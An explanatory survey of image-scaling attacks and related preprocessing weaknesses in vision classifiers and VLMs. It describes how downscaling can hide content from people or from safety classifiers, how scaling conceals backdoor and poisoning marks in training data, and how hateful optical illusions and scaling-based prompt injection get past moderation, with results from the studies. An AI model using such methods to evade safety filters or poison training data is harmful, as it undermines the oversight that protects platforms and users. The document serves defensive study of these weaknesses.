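A resize that uses every pixel still loses some detail. The resize null space is the set of changes to an image that don't affect the resized result. For nearest neighbour, it includes any change to the ignored pixels. A wider kernel still has a null space, as in the earlier example where averaging turned black and white stripes into plain grey.

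Most image libraries downscale with whole-number weights. Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) prove in *Certified Interface Aliases* that every such downscaler, including those that average areas, has a null space, which is a set of pixel changes that leave the resized image unchanged. Some of these changes are too large to fit between 0 and 255, so not every resize can be exploited. Of 20 bicubic configurations, 17 allowed usable changes, all at whole-number ratios, and the method ruled out usable changes in the other three.

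The researchers used this to make pairs of images that had different correct answers, such as one with three marks and one with two, but became identical after preprocessing. All 45 attempts on three VLM pipelines succeeded, and all 147 control attempts failed, as the theory predicted. Such changes are much harder to place in ordinary pictures. The researchers first resized 200 benchmark images to a suitable ratio, but only 48 produced a working pair, and only 8 of those pairs had clearly legible marks.

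In erasure, the third effect, a person can see a mark that leaves no trace in the downscaled copy the model receives, but erasure does not let an attacker make that copy show something else. A wide kernel removes most of an attacker's ability to substitute other content, but it does not prevent erasure.

### Would a person notice?

Quiring and colleagues tested their theory on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, with the classifier VGG19. They picked 600 photos at random and paired each with a photo of something else, which was meant to appear after downscaling. There were 120 pairs in each of five ranges of β: 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5, 5 to 7.5, and 7.5 to 10. If a pair's horizontal and vertical ratios differed, they used the smaller one to assign the range.

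For the first goal, an attack counted as successful if VGG19's top five predictions for the downscaled copy and for the intended picture shared a label. The attacks succeeded against the nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic methods of all three libraries. Pillow's bilinear method was the only partial exception, with a success rate of 87%, because the researchers found no workable attack image for some pairs of photos. On this measure alone, Pillow would look hardly safer than the others.

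The libraries differed on the second goal. Thirty-six people looked at altered images, three from each range, and said whether they could see the subject of the original photo, the subject of the hidden one, or something unrelated. They could choose more than one answer, and the attack succeeded only if they chose the original subject alone. For OpenCV and TensorFlow, participants missed most of the alterations once β was above 5. For Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, they noticed the hidden subject every time.

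The pattern fits the bound. At β = 5, a fixed bilinear kernel uses at most 16% of the pixels and a fixed bicubic kernel at most 64%, and both shares fall quickly as β increases. Pillow's shares don't fall, except with its nearest-neighbour method, whose kernel is one pixel wide, as in other libraries.

A smaller demonstration in the same paper hides a cat in another picture and varies the kernel width and β one at a time. At β = 4, a kernel one pixel wide uses 6% of the image, and the cat was invisible at full size. A kernel two pixels wide uses 25%, and the cat was visible. A kernel four pixels wide uses every pixel, and the attack failed. Keeping the width at one but lowering β to 1.3 raised the share to as much as 59%, and the file became a blend of both pictures.

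Quiring and colleagues also compared the files using the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of how closely two images match. They treated values above 25 decibels (a typical error of about 14 levels per pixel) as a strong match and values below 15 decibels (about 45 levels) as a failed attack. For OpenCV and TensorFlow, the ratio rose with β and passed 25 decibels, in line with what the viewers reported.

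The question listed the hidden subject as a possible answer, which gave these viewers an advantage that real ones lack. The result for OpenCV and TensorFlow is more worrying for that reason, since people missed the hidden picture even with its name in front of them. The result for Pillow is also less reassuring than "every time" sounds, because a moderator who glances at hundreds of images an hour, with no reason to look for a second picture, would probably miss some of those traces.

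### Deceiving the machine or the person

In the examples so far, a person sees something harmless and the machine receives something else. *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, by Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University, describes the reverse, in which people can see restricted content at full size while an automated filter receives a harmless picture and lets the file through. Lohn gives the example of dissidents posting images that a censor's software would otherwise block. The same method could get violent or sexual images past a platform's safety classifier.

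Lohn also showed that one file can hold a different picture for each of several models. The sloth photo mentioned earlier was 3744×6660 pixels and became a shark when resized to 299×299, Inception's input size. The shark needed only about 1.4% of the photo's pixels, which left room for a third picture. Another version of the file also became a boat at 224×224, the input size of the classifier VGG16. The two resizes shared a few pixels, so bits of the boat showed in the shark's belly.

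Developers who run two classifiers with different input sizes therefore can't assume that the classifiers will catch each other's mistakes, at least if both use fixed kernels. In Lohn's larger test, however, the attack did affect the second classifier. The test used 1,000 altered images, each 2000×2000 pixels, with hidden pictures meant for Inception, and they almost always fooled it. VGG16, working at 224×224, never gave the hidden picture as its top answer, but its accuracy on the visible picture fell from 71.3% to 34.3% because stray pixels from the hidden one ended up in its input.

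The hidden picture thus appears in full only at one exact size. When the image was resized to one pixel above or below 299, the shark appeared only in the corners. Many apps shrink photos before uploading them, which could accidentally destroy a hidden picture if the attacker hadn't planned for that step. The remaining noise may still confuse a classifier, as it did VGG16. For a safety filter, confusion alone can be harmful if it lowers a forbidden image's score below the threshold.

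### Altered training data

Developers often rely on people to check training images against their labels, and the 2017 preprint warned that scaling could defeat this check. In *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, Quiring and Rieck (2020) tested the idea with two known ways of corrupting training data.

The first is a backdoor, in which a network learns to give a particular answer whenever a small mark appears in the picture. The mark is normally visible, so anyone who audits the images may find it. Quiring and Rieck used scaling to make it appear only in the downscaled copy. They worked with CIFAR-10, which contains 32×32 pictures in ten categories, and enlarged the pictures to 256×256 so that they could be downscaled. When 5% of the training images carried the mark, the attacker had almost perfect control over the network's answers to marked pictures, and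 the network's accuracy on ordinary ones barely changed. Hiding the mark by scaling did not make the attack less effective, whether it was hidden only in the pictures shown to the trained network or in the training images as well.

The other method leaves every label correct. To make the network misclassify one specific picture, for example to call a certain dog a cat, the attacker adds a faint trace of the dog to many training pictures of cats. A careful reviewer can see this trace unless an image-scaling attack hides it, in which case the reviewer sees an ordinary cat with a correct label. Across 50 combinations of categories, hiding the trace lowered the success rate only slightly.

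The second method, which spread a faint trace over the whole picture, was also easier to hide. The small mark had sharp contrast and left noise in its part of the full-size picture that a close look could reveal. Quiring and Rieck found the noise from the faint trace imperceptible, but they based this on example images rather than a study with viewers.

The experiment is small by current standards. The network was simple, the mark was plain and needed many altered images, and the source pictures were enlargements, which have less natural texture than real photos of that size. The attacker must also know the network's input size and resizing method before training starts. Quiring and Rieck think this is realistic for an insider or for an outside firm hired to train the network. A reviewer could still look at the downscaled copies, where both the mark and the ghost are present.

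Other researchers have used concealed training data for tasks beyond classification. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes training images of roads whose lane markings match their annotations at full size. After the resize, the picture shows a road running in a different direction, so the correct annotation becomes wrong. *TransCAB* (2022) extends the idea to object detectors, which locate things in a picture as well as name them. The method for classifiers needed changes to suit the way detectors use their training data.

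### Camera raw data

An attacker could also interfere before the image file is created. A camera's sensor produces raw data, which the camera converts into an ordinary picture by filling in colours, reducing noise and adjusting tones. Li and Chen (2022), in *Adversarial RAW*, asked whether a picture that an attacker hid in the raw data could survive that conversion.

The tests used photographs of 86 scenes taken with a Canon camera. The altered raw files were run through three software pipelines that convert raw files to images. Two were simple enough to analyse completely. The third, an open-source program called OpenISP, stood in for a pipeline whose inner workings an attacker doesn't know. At the recommended setting, the downscaled picture came out as intended in every test on all three. In tests of 50 files each, the altered files also fooled several standard classifiers and Baidu's animal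 recognition service.

For the second goal, Li and Chen used a numerical limit of 0.025 on the difference between the original and altered pictures, again without human viewers. With OpenISP, every nearest-neighbour result stayed well under the limit. Bicubic resizing gave a larger difference for each of the five hidden pictures, and one exceeded the limit. The pixel-share bound predicts this order, since a wider kernel forces the attacker to change more of the image.

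This scenario is demanding because the attacker has to change data between the sensor and the converter. The 2017 preprint noted that someone who controls a sensor can feed worse inputs into a system directly, and that a scaling attack would add only concealment. The tests also ran in software on a computer, so they don't show that anyone could carry out the attack inside a working camera or by placing an object in front of one.

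### How far the results carry over to present systems

These studies tested software that is now old. The library versions in the 2020 comparison and the results for the four commercial services date from 2019. Three of those services said at the time that they were fixing the problem, but none of the early papers reports a follow-up test. Companies that run closed models rarely publish their resampling kernel, the part of the bound that outsiders would most want to know.

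Newer networks also take larger inputs. VGG19 and Inception had small inputs, so even a modest photo gave the attacker a large β. For the 12-megapixel phone photo from the first section, β is about 1.8 for recent Claude models. At that ratio, even a fixed bilinear kernel covers every pixel, so the attack has no ignored pixels to exploit. Reducing the same photo to 224×224 for a small safety classifier gives a β of 17.9 across and 13.4 down. With a fixed bilinear kernel, at most 1.7% of the photo's pixels would affect the resized image. If a product uses such a classifier to filter images for the larger model, the classifier could be far more exposed than the model, although this depends entirely on the kernel. A larger upload would raise β for both, up to the service's size limit.

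An image-scaling attack on a classifier succeeds once the resize produces a clean picture of, say, a wolf, because the classifier will label it "wolf". When the resize reveals hidden text to a VLM, the attack succeeds only if the model reads the text and then acts on it, and it may do neither. Recent tests on VLMs measure whether the whole attack succeeds, and their results differ widely. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) reports a success rate of 84.5% against Gemini 2.5 Flash, while *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports that a related attack on four closed models averaged under 7% when the reduced image was 224 pixels a side.

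## Patches, tiles and details lost before the model sees them

Most current vision encoders are vision transformers, which cut the resized picture into small square patches and turn each one into a vector. Some VLMs also cut a large picture into bigger crops, called tiles, and encode each tile separately. The image's exact position and size determine where the cuts fall, so a one-pixel change in either can change a model's answer even when the resize works well.

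### Patch embedding

LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM often used in research, pads each image to a square and resizes it to 336 × 336 pixels, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). Its encoder then divides the image into a 24 × 24 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide, and the language model receives one vector per patch, or 576 in total.

Each patch holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values. The encoder arranges them in a list x and multiplies the list by a table of learned weights W:

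v = Wx

Every number in the vector v is therefore a weighted sum of the pixels in one patch. All patches share the same weights. This step is called patch embedding, and the layers after it compare and combine the vectors.

A resize also computes weighted sums of neighbouring pixels. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, point out that patch embedding is equivalent to sliding one set of weights across the picture and computing a result only once per patch width. This resembles a downscale with β = 14, except that a resize produces one value per colour for each block, while patch embedding produces hundreds of differently weighted sums. A vector of 768 numbers, a common length, has room for all 588 values in a patch, so this step doesn't have to discard anything, but whether a trained encoder keeps every detail depends on its weights.

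The vectors produced by patch embedding depend on where details fall in the patch grid. Suppose a white line one pixel wide runs down the last column of a patch. If the picture moves one pixel to the right, the line lands in the first column of the next patch. The first patch's vector now represents a plain area, and the next patch's vector represents a line. If the picture moves by exactly 14 pixels, the width of a patch, the contents of each patch move unchanged into the next one.

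*SmoothShift* (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5 on shifted adversarial examples, which are images with small computed changes that push a network to a wrong answer. In one case, shifting the image by three pixels restored the right answer, but shifting it by 14 did not. Most shifts weakened the attacks substantially, but accuracy on attacked images dipped at shifts of one and two patch widths. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed fairly stable. The attacks apparently depended on how the altered pixels lined up within each patch.

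How well an encoder preserves ordinary details can also depend on how they align with its patches. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) measured how accurately decoders could recover the cells of a grid from an encoder's vectors. Every image was 512×512 pixels, divided into patches 16 pixels wide. Cells that lay inside a patch were easier to recover than cells split by a patch boundary. Denser grids were generally harder to recover, but accuracy could differ considerably between two grids of nearly the same density.

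### Aliasing inside the encoder

Patch embedding also samples the picture. The first numbers of all the patch vectors form a 24×24 grid, with one sample every 14 pixels. This grid can only represent patterns that repeat every 28 pixels or more. The learned weights aren't guaranteed to block finer patterns, and any that get through alias into coarser ones, as they do when an image is resized.

Anyone who looks at the resized copy can see aliasing from the resize, but the copy can look normal when aliasing happens inside the encoder, because that affects only the network's internal numbers. The usual symptom is that the network's output changes when the picture moves slightly. An attacker can't calculate aliasing inside the encoder from the resize formula, because it depends on the learned weights.

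Researchers first measured the problem in convolutional networks, an older design that reduces the picture in several stages. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) found that a fixed one-pixel change altered the networks' top answer about 30% of the time. Each test image was a resized picture placed inside a larger one. The networks had not been trained on images like this, which may have raised the figure.

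Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested newer encoders with a more realistic shift. They resized each photo to 256×256 pixels, took a 224×224 crop, and moved the crop by one pixel. One column or row left the picture and a new one entered, as when a camera turns slightly. They then checked two things: whether the predicted label changed, and whether the encoder's output still had the same nearest match among 1,300 photos of the same kind of object. Here is how often each one changed:

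| Encoder | Nearest match, worst shift | Nearest match, random shift | Label, worst shift | Label, random shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 38% | 15% | 7% | 2% |
| OpenCLIP | 43% | 18% | 15% | 6% |
| Alias-free convolutional network | 10% | 4% | 3% | 1% |

The nearest match is a demanding test, since 1,300 photos of the same kind of object probably include many that match almost equally well. The labels were much more stable. The label matters more for a safety classifier, although a small change in the encoder's output could still move a borderline image across the threshold.

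The alias-free network in the last row has antialiasing built into its layers. Its design guarantees the same output when the picture is shifted and the pixels that leave one side re-enter on the other. The guarantee doesn't cover shifts that bring in new content, which is why the network's output still changed in this test.

Shifting an image slightly can also change a VLM's answer. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, moved images sideways by up to 16 pixels, wrapping the edges around. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was asked whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies, and a two-pixel shift changed its answer from "yes" to "no". Across five open models, at least one shift changed the answer for 11% to 24% of images. For two closed models, the figures were 19% (GPT-4o) and 17% (Gemini 2.0 Flash). Any single shift changed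 only 4% to 8% of answers.

*Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same result for the more recent Qwen3-VL-2B. Shifts changed the answer at least once for 17% of images. They turned 694 right answers into wrong ones and 618 wrong answers into right ones, so they mostly made the model inconsistent rather than worse. Larger models were more accurate but no more stable.

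These VLM figures reflect both kinds of aliasing. The shift came before the model's own preprocessing, so it also changed the resized pixels in any model that resizes its input. Shifman and Weiss shifted the crop after resizing the image, so their results are better evidence about the encoder itself.

### Antialiasing layers in vision transformers

Blurring the picture before patch embedding samples it would reduce aliasing but remove far too much detail. For a 224×224 picture cut into a 14×14 grid of patches, a filter strong enough to prevent all aliasing at that step would leave about as much detail as a 14×14 thumbnail. The network can use fine detail even when it represents the position of that detail inconsistently.

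*Blending Anti-Aliasing into Vision Transformer* (Qian, Shao and colleagues, 2021) tested smoothing filters at several points in a network. The classifier DeiT-S had an accuracy of 79.8% without a filter, 79.5% with one right after patch embedding, and 80.7% with one after attention, the operation in which patches exchange information. A second network showed the same pattern.

Michaeli and Soudry went further and replaced every part of a transformer that responds inconsistently to shifts. Their version shrinks the image in several small steps, filtering it mildly before each, and uses a different form of attention. In the larger of their two networks, accuracy on ordinary images fell only slightly, from 82.0% to 81.8%. The share of predictions that stayed the same after a random whole-pixel shift rose from 91.4% to 99.5%. Under the worst shift of up to six pixels in each direction, accuracy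 was 81.3%, compared with 70.9% for the original design.

This took 487 hours of training instead of 69. The networks were also small image classifiers, so it is unclear whether the method would work as well in the much larger encoders of current VLMs.

Developers can also average the encoder's outputs over several positions of the patch grid, without changing the encoder itself. Ercan (2026), in *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, used four positions for tasks that require an answer for every pixel, such as outlining the objects in a street scene. The score on the street-scene task rose from 52.90 to 53.53 out of 100, while processing time per image rose from 21 to 88 milliseconds. Averaging over four ordinary image shifts scored 53.22, so about half of the gain didn't require any special treatment of the patch grid. Using 16 grid positions instead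 of four added almost nothing. The fixed grid therefore lowers accuracy on this task, but apparently not by much on average.

### Tiles and a small overview

Tiling lets an encoder with a small fixed input size process a large photo in parts, at higher resolution than if the whole photo were shrunk to fit. *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* (2024) describes how InternVL, a family of open models, does this. The preprocessor chooses the grid of 448×448 tiles that best fits the image's proportions, resizes the image to fill that grid, and cuts it up. If there is more than one tile, it can also add a 448×448 thumbnail of the whole image as an overview.

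InternVL3.5 divides each tile into 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches, then merges the vectors for every 2×2 block of patches into one, which leaves 256 vectors per tile. An 896×896 image fills four tiles and also gets a thumbnail, so it becomes 5 × 256 = 1,280 vectors, as *VTCBench* (2025) calculates. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) used a limit of 12 tiles in its tests, so with the thumbnail an image could become at most 13 × 256 = 3,328 vectors.

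Under that limit, the 4000×3000 phone photo from the first section would fill a grid four tiles wide and three high, or 1792×1344 pixels, with β = 2.2. Its thumbnail would have a β of 8.9 across and 6.7 down, so the model receives the photo at two very different scales. Small print may survive only in the tiles, while a large shape spread over several tiles may be easier to recognise in the thumbnail. Anyone checking what the model received has to look at both the tiles and the thumbnail.

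Tiling can sharply increase the number of vectors used to encode an image. Liquid AI's LFM2 models encode an image of up to 262,144 pixels (512 × 512) as a single frame of 128 to 256 vectors. Above a preset threshold, they split the image into two to ten tiles, and a heavily tiled image takes about 2,800 vectors, according to the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025).

The size of the jump depends on the unit. GPT-5 scaled an image's short side to 768 pixels and counted the 512-pixel squares needed to cover it. If the long side was then 1,024 pixels, the image would need four squares. One more pixel would raise that to six. OpenAI's current calculator counts 32-pixel patches instead, so a 1024×1024 image takes 1,024 patches. One extra row of pixels would add 32 patches, or about 3%.

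### When one pixel changes the layout

A model's answer may change at these jumps because the pixels differ slightly or because the layout does. In *Reading Right, Answering Wrong*, Lin and colleagues tried to separate the two causes. For each source image, they made a pair of versions that differed by one pixel in height or width and fell on opposite sides of a layout threshold. They also made a control pair that differed by one pixel but shared a layout. They asked the model the same question about every version, measured how often its answer flipped between right and wrong within each type of pair, and subtracted the rate for control pairs from the rate for threshold pairs.

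The average difference of 5.6 percentage points mentioned earlier covers seven models and four question sets. The difference was positive in 27 of the 28 combinations and zero in the other. It was largest for questions about documents (7.3 points) and smallest for questions about general photos (3.8 points). InternVL3-8B had the highest average of any model, at 10.5 points, but that figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 22 to 95 images per question set.

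Next, the researchers forced the model to use the other layout for the same image, then changed the image while keeping the layout fixed. In all four model families tested, changing the layout caused more flips than changing the image, by 3.6 to 7.9 points. This is the study's strongest evidence that the layout itself matters.

Even a small change in layout can have an effect. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the two layouts differed by only about 7% in their number of vectors, yet crossing the threshold added 3.8 points. MiniCPM-V-4.5's layouts differed far more, but the effect was only slightly larger, at 4.9 points.

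Using the same layout for both images made the answers more consistent in every family. For three families, the larger layout also improved accuracy by 0.7 to 3.0 points, but it needed 24% to 44% more vectors than the models' normal processing. Qwen3 was very slightly less accurate with either layout.

Lin and colleagues then examined 300 wrong answers that a change of layout could correct. In 178 of them (59%), the model could still read out the relevant information in full when told what to read, even with the layout that had caused the error. In the case from the first section, where the layout went from four tiles to two, MiniCPM's wrong answer was "1". When directed to the text below the name "LOPEZ", it read "24", the correct answer, so the number had reached the model even though it answered the original question wrongly.

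An experiment on LLaVA-NeXT helps explain such errors. The researchers blocked the language model's access to vectors from the part of the image that held the answer, and corrected for the effect of blocking other areas. Blocking changed the answer in 82% of cases under the layout that produced right answers but only 38% under the layout that produced wrong ones, which suggests that the model relied less on the right part of the image under the second layout. When the model was told what to read, blocking had about the same effect under both layouts.

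Asking the model to check its answer corrected 33 of the 178 errors. Adding hints about where to look, and having the model write down what it read before answering, brought the total to 147. The last step raised it to 173, but part of that step used the correct values to choose among the model's own transcriptions. A real service wouldn't have those values, so 173 is the number recoverable in principle.

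These results make a classifier's failure harder to interpret. When a model misses a prohibited detail, preprocessing may have removed it, or the model may have received it and not used it. Keeping the patch size and preprocessing secret offers developers little protection. Using only ordinary queries, Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (*Steal the Patch Size*, 2026) recovered patch sizes and parts of the preprocessing from closed models, including versions of GPT and Claude.

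### Changes that a resize cancels out

In the other 122 errors, the model couldn't read out the full information even with guidance. This doesn't prove the information was missing, because a different instruction might have worked. Information loss from the resize, however, can be proved by arithmetic.

A resize that replaces each pair of pixels with their average turns both (100, 100) and (120, 80) into 100. A person who zooms in on the second pair in the original image sees a light pixel beside a dark one, but no computation on the average can recover which pair was there. The detail is erased rather than aliased, because 100 is the correct average for both pairs.

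Changes to an image that leave its resized version the same make up the resize null space, which is large whenever the reduction is large. Shrinking a phone photo with 36 million colour values to 224×224 leaves 150,528 values, so the null space contains at least 35.8 million independent directions of change. Most are fine texture that nobody would miss. They matter for safety only if some of these changes also alter what the image means to a person.

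### Pairs of images that no model can tell apart

Cakiroglu and colleagues call their pairs of images that differ only by such changes "certified interface aliases". In the pair where the first image has three marks and the second has two, the model has to judge the statement "there are three marks". The right verdict is "correct" for the first image and "incorrect" for the second.

Because the model receives exactly the same numbers both times, it has the same probability p of answering "correct". Its expected accuracy over the pair is

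½ × [p + (1 − p)] = ½.

A model that answers "correct" 90% of the time will be right on 90% of trials with the first image and 10% with the second, an average of 50%. A larger model, longer reasoning or a vote among several answers can't raise that average, because none of them adds information about the picture. Only re-examining the source image could. If such pairs make up a fraction κ of a test, no model can average more than 1 − κ/2 on it, which is 90% when κ is 20%.

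The proof requires exact equality, since even a tiny difference could let some model tell the images apart. The researchers therefore compared cryptographic fingerprints of everything the preprocessor produced, including information about image size. Here is how the three model tests mentioned earlier and their controls came out:

| Test | Pairs with identical inputs |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 15 of 15 |
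| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 10 of 10 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 20 of 20 |
| Control: equally strong changes outside the null space | 0 of 45 |
| Control: no downscaling | 0 of 30 |
| Control: approximate null-space changes, rounded to whole numbers | 0 of 72 |

In the last control, about 1% of the output values still differed, so an approximate calculation isn't enough. VisualPRM-8B was the hardest case because it uses nine tiles and a low-resolution thumbnail, and a change had to cancel out in both. Adding a thumbnail therefore doesn't automatically protect a tiled model.

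The researchers also ran 18 of these pairs through the models, eight through Qwen and ten through LLaVA, and compared the logits, the raw scores that determine the answer. The difference between the two images' logits was exactly zero for every pair and nonzero for all 18 matching controls. They couldn't score VisualPRM because its language model returned invalid numbers.

Accuracy alone would have been misleading, because the models also scored close to 50% on control pairs that were not downscaled, even though the two inputs in each pair differed. A score near 50% therefore doesn't show whether downscaling removed the difference between two images or the model failed to use it.

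In the audit of 20 bicubic resize settings, the 17 that allowed such pairs had β equal to 2, 3, 4 or 6, and the three that ruled them out had β equal to 1.5 or 2.5. At β = 1.5, even the smallest change that cancels would require pixel differences of billions of brightness levels, but only 255 are available. Four of the 20 settings, including two of the three that ruled out pairs, used image sizes that differ from the model's defaults, so the totals are weaker evidence about which models are safe as shipped than they might seem.

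A negative verdict also rules out only one family of constructions, in which the change cancels exactly and can be added to any suitable image. Two images might still become identical for another reason, such as rounding. The guarantee of chance accuracy fails if the model also receives the full-resolution image, for example through a separate branch. Recompressing the file as a JPEG can also stop a pair from becoming identical.

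Such collisions are unlikely to happen by accident, since none of the 200 benchmark images the study examined had an original size that gave a whole-number ratio. An attacker can choose the size of an upload, but the study measured only whether images could be told apart and did not test whether collisions could get harmful content past a safety classifier.

The pairs also don't show why a model gets an ordinary image wrong. Cakiroglu and colleagues tried to predict, from the preprocessed image alone, when a model should take another look or reason for longer. On 1,280 ordinary test items, their method did no better than accepting the first answer. They didn't measure what share of errors on ordinary images comes from detail removed by preprocessing.

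## Safety classifiers and images whose meaning depends on scale

A safety classifier can miss forbidden content in an image for two reasons. Resizing may have removed or replaced the content in the classifier's copy, while people or the main model still receive it. Or the classifier's copy may contain the content, but its encoder doesn't recognise it. A different resizing method can fix the first problem, but it won't help when the classifier misses a slur that a person could read in the same resized copy.

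Anyone who can see the classifier's exact input can tell which failure occurred. This is easy with an open model, but commercial services generally return only a verdict, so outsiders have to rely on documentation and tests.

### What the documentation says about input sizes

Image resizing is documented better for some safety classifiers than for others. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, Llama Guard 4 divides an image into 336×336-pixel tiles and adds an overview of the same size. For the 4000×3000 phone photo from the first section, the overview has a β of 11.9 across and 8.9 down. ShieldGemma 2 uses Gemma 3's 896×896 input, but Google's *ShieldGemma model card* gives neither an input size nor a resizing method.

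Commercial moderation services tend to publish the image sizes they accept, but not the sizes their models receive. Microsoft's *Exercise* on image guardrails, a tutorial for developers, lists upload limits of 50×50 to 7200×7200 pixels and 4 MB, but not the model's input size. Like Claude, the service analyses only the first frame of an animation. Microsoft also offers a version that reads the text in an image and analyses it together with the picture. *FAQ / Image Moderation* from Sightengine, another moderation company, advises customers not to shrink images below 300×300 pixels because accuracy may suffer.

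None of the image-scaling studies described earlier attacked a dedicated safety classifier, although *Downscaling Attack and Defense* raises the possibility of evading a censor's software. A safety classifier that downscales images with a narrow, fixed kernel would probably be vulnerable too, but this is an inference, and a closed service's published limits aren't enough to check it.

The evidence is better for erasure, which needs no attacker. Vohra and Xu measured how large text had to be for VLMs to read it correctly half the time. Claude Sonnet needed text of 4.2 pixels on a 1,024-pixel canvas but 12 pixels on an 8,000-pixel canvas, which the service shrinks much more. For Gemini Flash, the required size rose from 4.2 to 13.2 pixels. Wherever a service shrank the images, the text's size in the model's copy predicted success better than its size in the original.

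Those tests covered only main models, but the same arithmetic applies to classifiers. If a classifier shrinks an image more than the main model does, some small print will be legible only to the main model. A threat written in the corner of a large screenshot could get past the classifier for this reason alone.

### Hate messages hidden in ordinary scenes

*Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies hateful images that classifiers miss even though the content survives downscaling. The researchers used an image generator to produce scenes, such as a forest or a desert, whose broad areas of light and dark also form a slur or a hate symbol. Viewers notice the scene up close, but the slur or symbol stands out from a distance or in a blurred or shrunken copy.

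This is coarse-scale content, not aliasing. The message is already in the full-size file, so antialiasing can't remove it.

The team combined 62 messages (23 slurs and phrases, and 39 pictures of symbols) with 30 scenes to make 1,860 images. Three annotators from the team checked each image and decided by majority vote. They found a complete message in 1,571 images, noticing it in the unaltered picture in 1,031 cases and only after blurring or zooming out in the other 540.

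Qu and colleagues ran the 1,571 images through six moderation classifiers. They also tested the 62 messages displayed plainly, with no scene around them. Every image in both sets was hateful, so "accuracy" here simply means the share that a classifier flagged:

| Classifier | Plain text | Plain symbols | Hidden text | Hidden symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Omni | 4.3% | 2.6% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
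| Google SafeSearch | 0% | 15.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| Microsoft Image Moderation | 0% | 12.8% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Microsoft Multimodal Moderation | 21.7% | 43.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 65.2% | 23.1% | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| Q16 | 69.6% | 84.6% | 20.9% | 24.5% |

Q16, an open-source classifier, had the best overall result on hidden messages, at 24.5%. Even among symbols that the annotators had noticed at once, it flagged only 25.8%.

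The hiding can't be blamed for all of this failure, because some classifiers also missed most of the plain messages. Omni flagged one of the 23 plain texts and one of the 39 plain symbols. SafeSearch and Microsoft's Image Moderation flagged none of the texts and only a handful of the symbols. A classifier that misses a slur in plain view will presumably also miss it when it is hidden in an image of a forest, so its near-zero score on the hidden version is almost no evidence of how it handles optical illusions.

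Policy coverage may explain some of these misses. Omni, Q16 and the Stable Diffusion checker gave no separate score for hate, so the researchers used each classifier's general score for unsafe images. ShieldGemma 2, which was not in the test, has a similar gap because Google limited its training to sexual, dangerous and violent content.

Three classifiers flagged a fair number of plain messages, so their lower detection rates on hidden ones are evidence that hiding a message makes it harder to detect. Q16 fell from 84.6% to 24.5% on symbols, the Stable Diffusion checker from 65.2% to 3.3% on text, and Microsoft's Multimodal Moderation from 43.6% to 0.2% on symbols. Q16 also flagged 17% of harmless illusions that contained only digits, so it may have flagged many of the hateful ones because of their style rather than their message.

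Nine VLMs did worse than Q16. Their highest overall score was 10.2%, which the open model LLaVA-NeXT reached on hidden text when prompted to work through the image step by step. On the more visible text alone, it reached 17.0%. Google's Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 2 both flagged 87.0% of the plain texts and 89.7% of the plain symbols, but neither flagged more than 4.3% of the illusions. GPT-4o flagged every plain message, but this was guaranteed because Qu and colleagues had used it to screen the candidates and dropped those it didn't consider hateful.

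The researchers also ran a test that didn't involve hate policy. They made 260 illusions containing digits and asked the VLMs what was hidden there. No model identified more than 9.5%. Naming a digit requires no knowledge of policy, so these VLMs must have trouble recognising the shape.

The models in this study are old, and the commercial classifiers may have changed since. Qu and colleagues reported the weaknesses to the platforms concerned.

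### How far the encoder is to blame

Qu and colleagues attribute the failures to the vision encoder. Q16, the Stable Diffusion checker, LLaVA and the CogVLM models all use versions of CLIP, an encoder trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions to give each image a vector similar to its caption's. When they plotted CLIP's vectors for the illusions, images of the same scene clustered together whatever message they contained. The vectors also matched descriptions of the scene better than the text of the message. Maps of the image areas CLIP associated with a word highlighted the right places for "truck" and "red bricks", but not for words describing the hidden symbol.

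The study's explanation is that captions usually describe the most obvious thing in a picture, that CLIP's training data contained few such illusions, and that CLIP's processing is fixed, whereas a person can shift attention between detail and overall shape. The study doesn't test these causes separately. Its analysis doesn't cover the closed commercial services, whose encoders are unknown, and can't explain why Omni passed 22 of 23 plain texts.

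Training experiments also support the encoder account. With CLIP frozen, two simple classifiers trained on top of it reached 62% and 64% accuracy on a mixture of hateful and harmless illusions. When Qu and colleagues also trained CLIP, the better method reached 93.8%. The dataset is small, though, and they warn that a classifier trained on it could overfit.

*When MLLMs miss what humans read* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,076 images, mostly profile photos, from a working moderation pipeline. People had worked web domains, contact details and slogans into the coarse structure of these pictures, and the reviewing model reported no text. Six participants transcribed the images with a score of 98.6 out of 100, where 100 means a perfect match to the correct text. Qwen3.5-9B scored 26.5, Claude Opus 5 scored 22.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 18.2 and GPT-6 Astra scored 8.3. These results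 show that the problem has persisted in much newer models and that people already exploit it outside the laboratory. Because the collection consists of difficult cases, the scores don't measure how often such images get past moderation.

To find out what Qwen3.5-9B's encoder retains, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, on its vectors for matched pairs of synthetic images, one with hidden text and one without. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probes detected hidden text with an AUC of at least 0.956. They were much worse at identifying which character was hidden, with a best AUC of 0.718 for Chinese characters and 0.612 for Latin letters.

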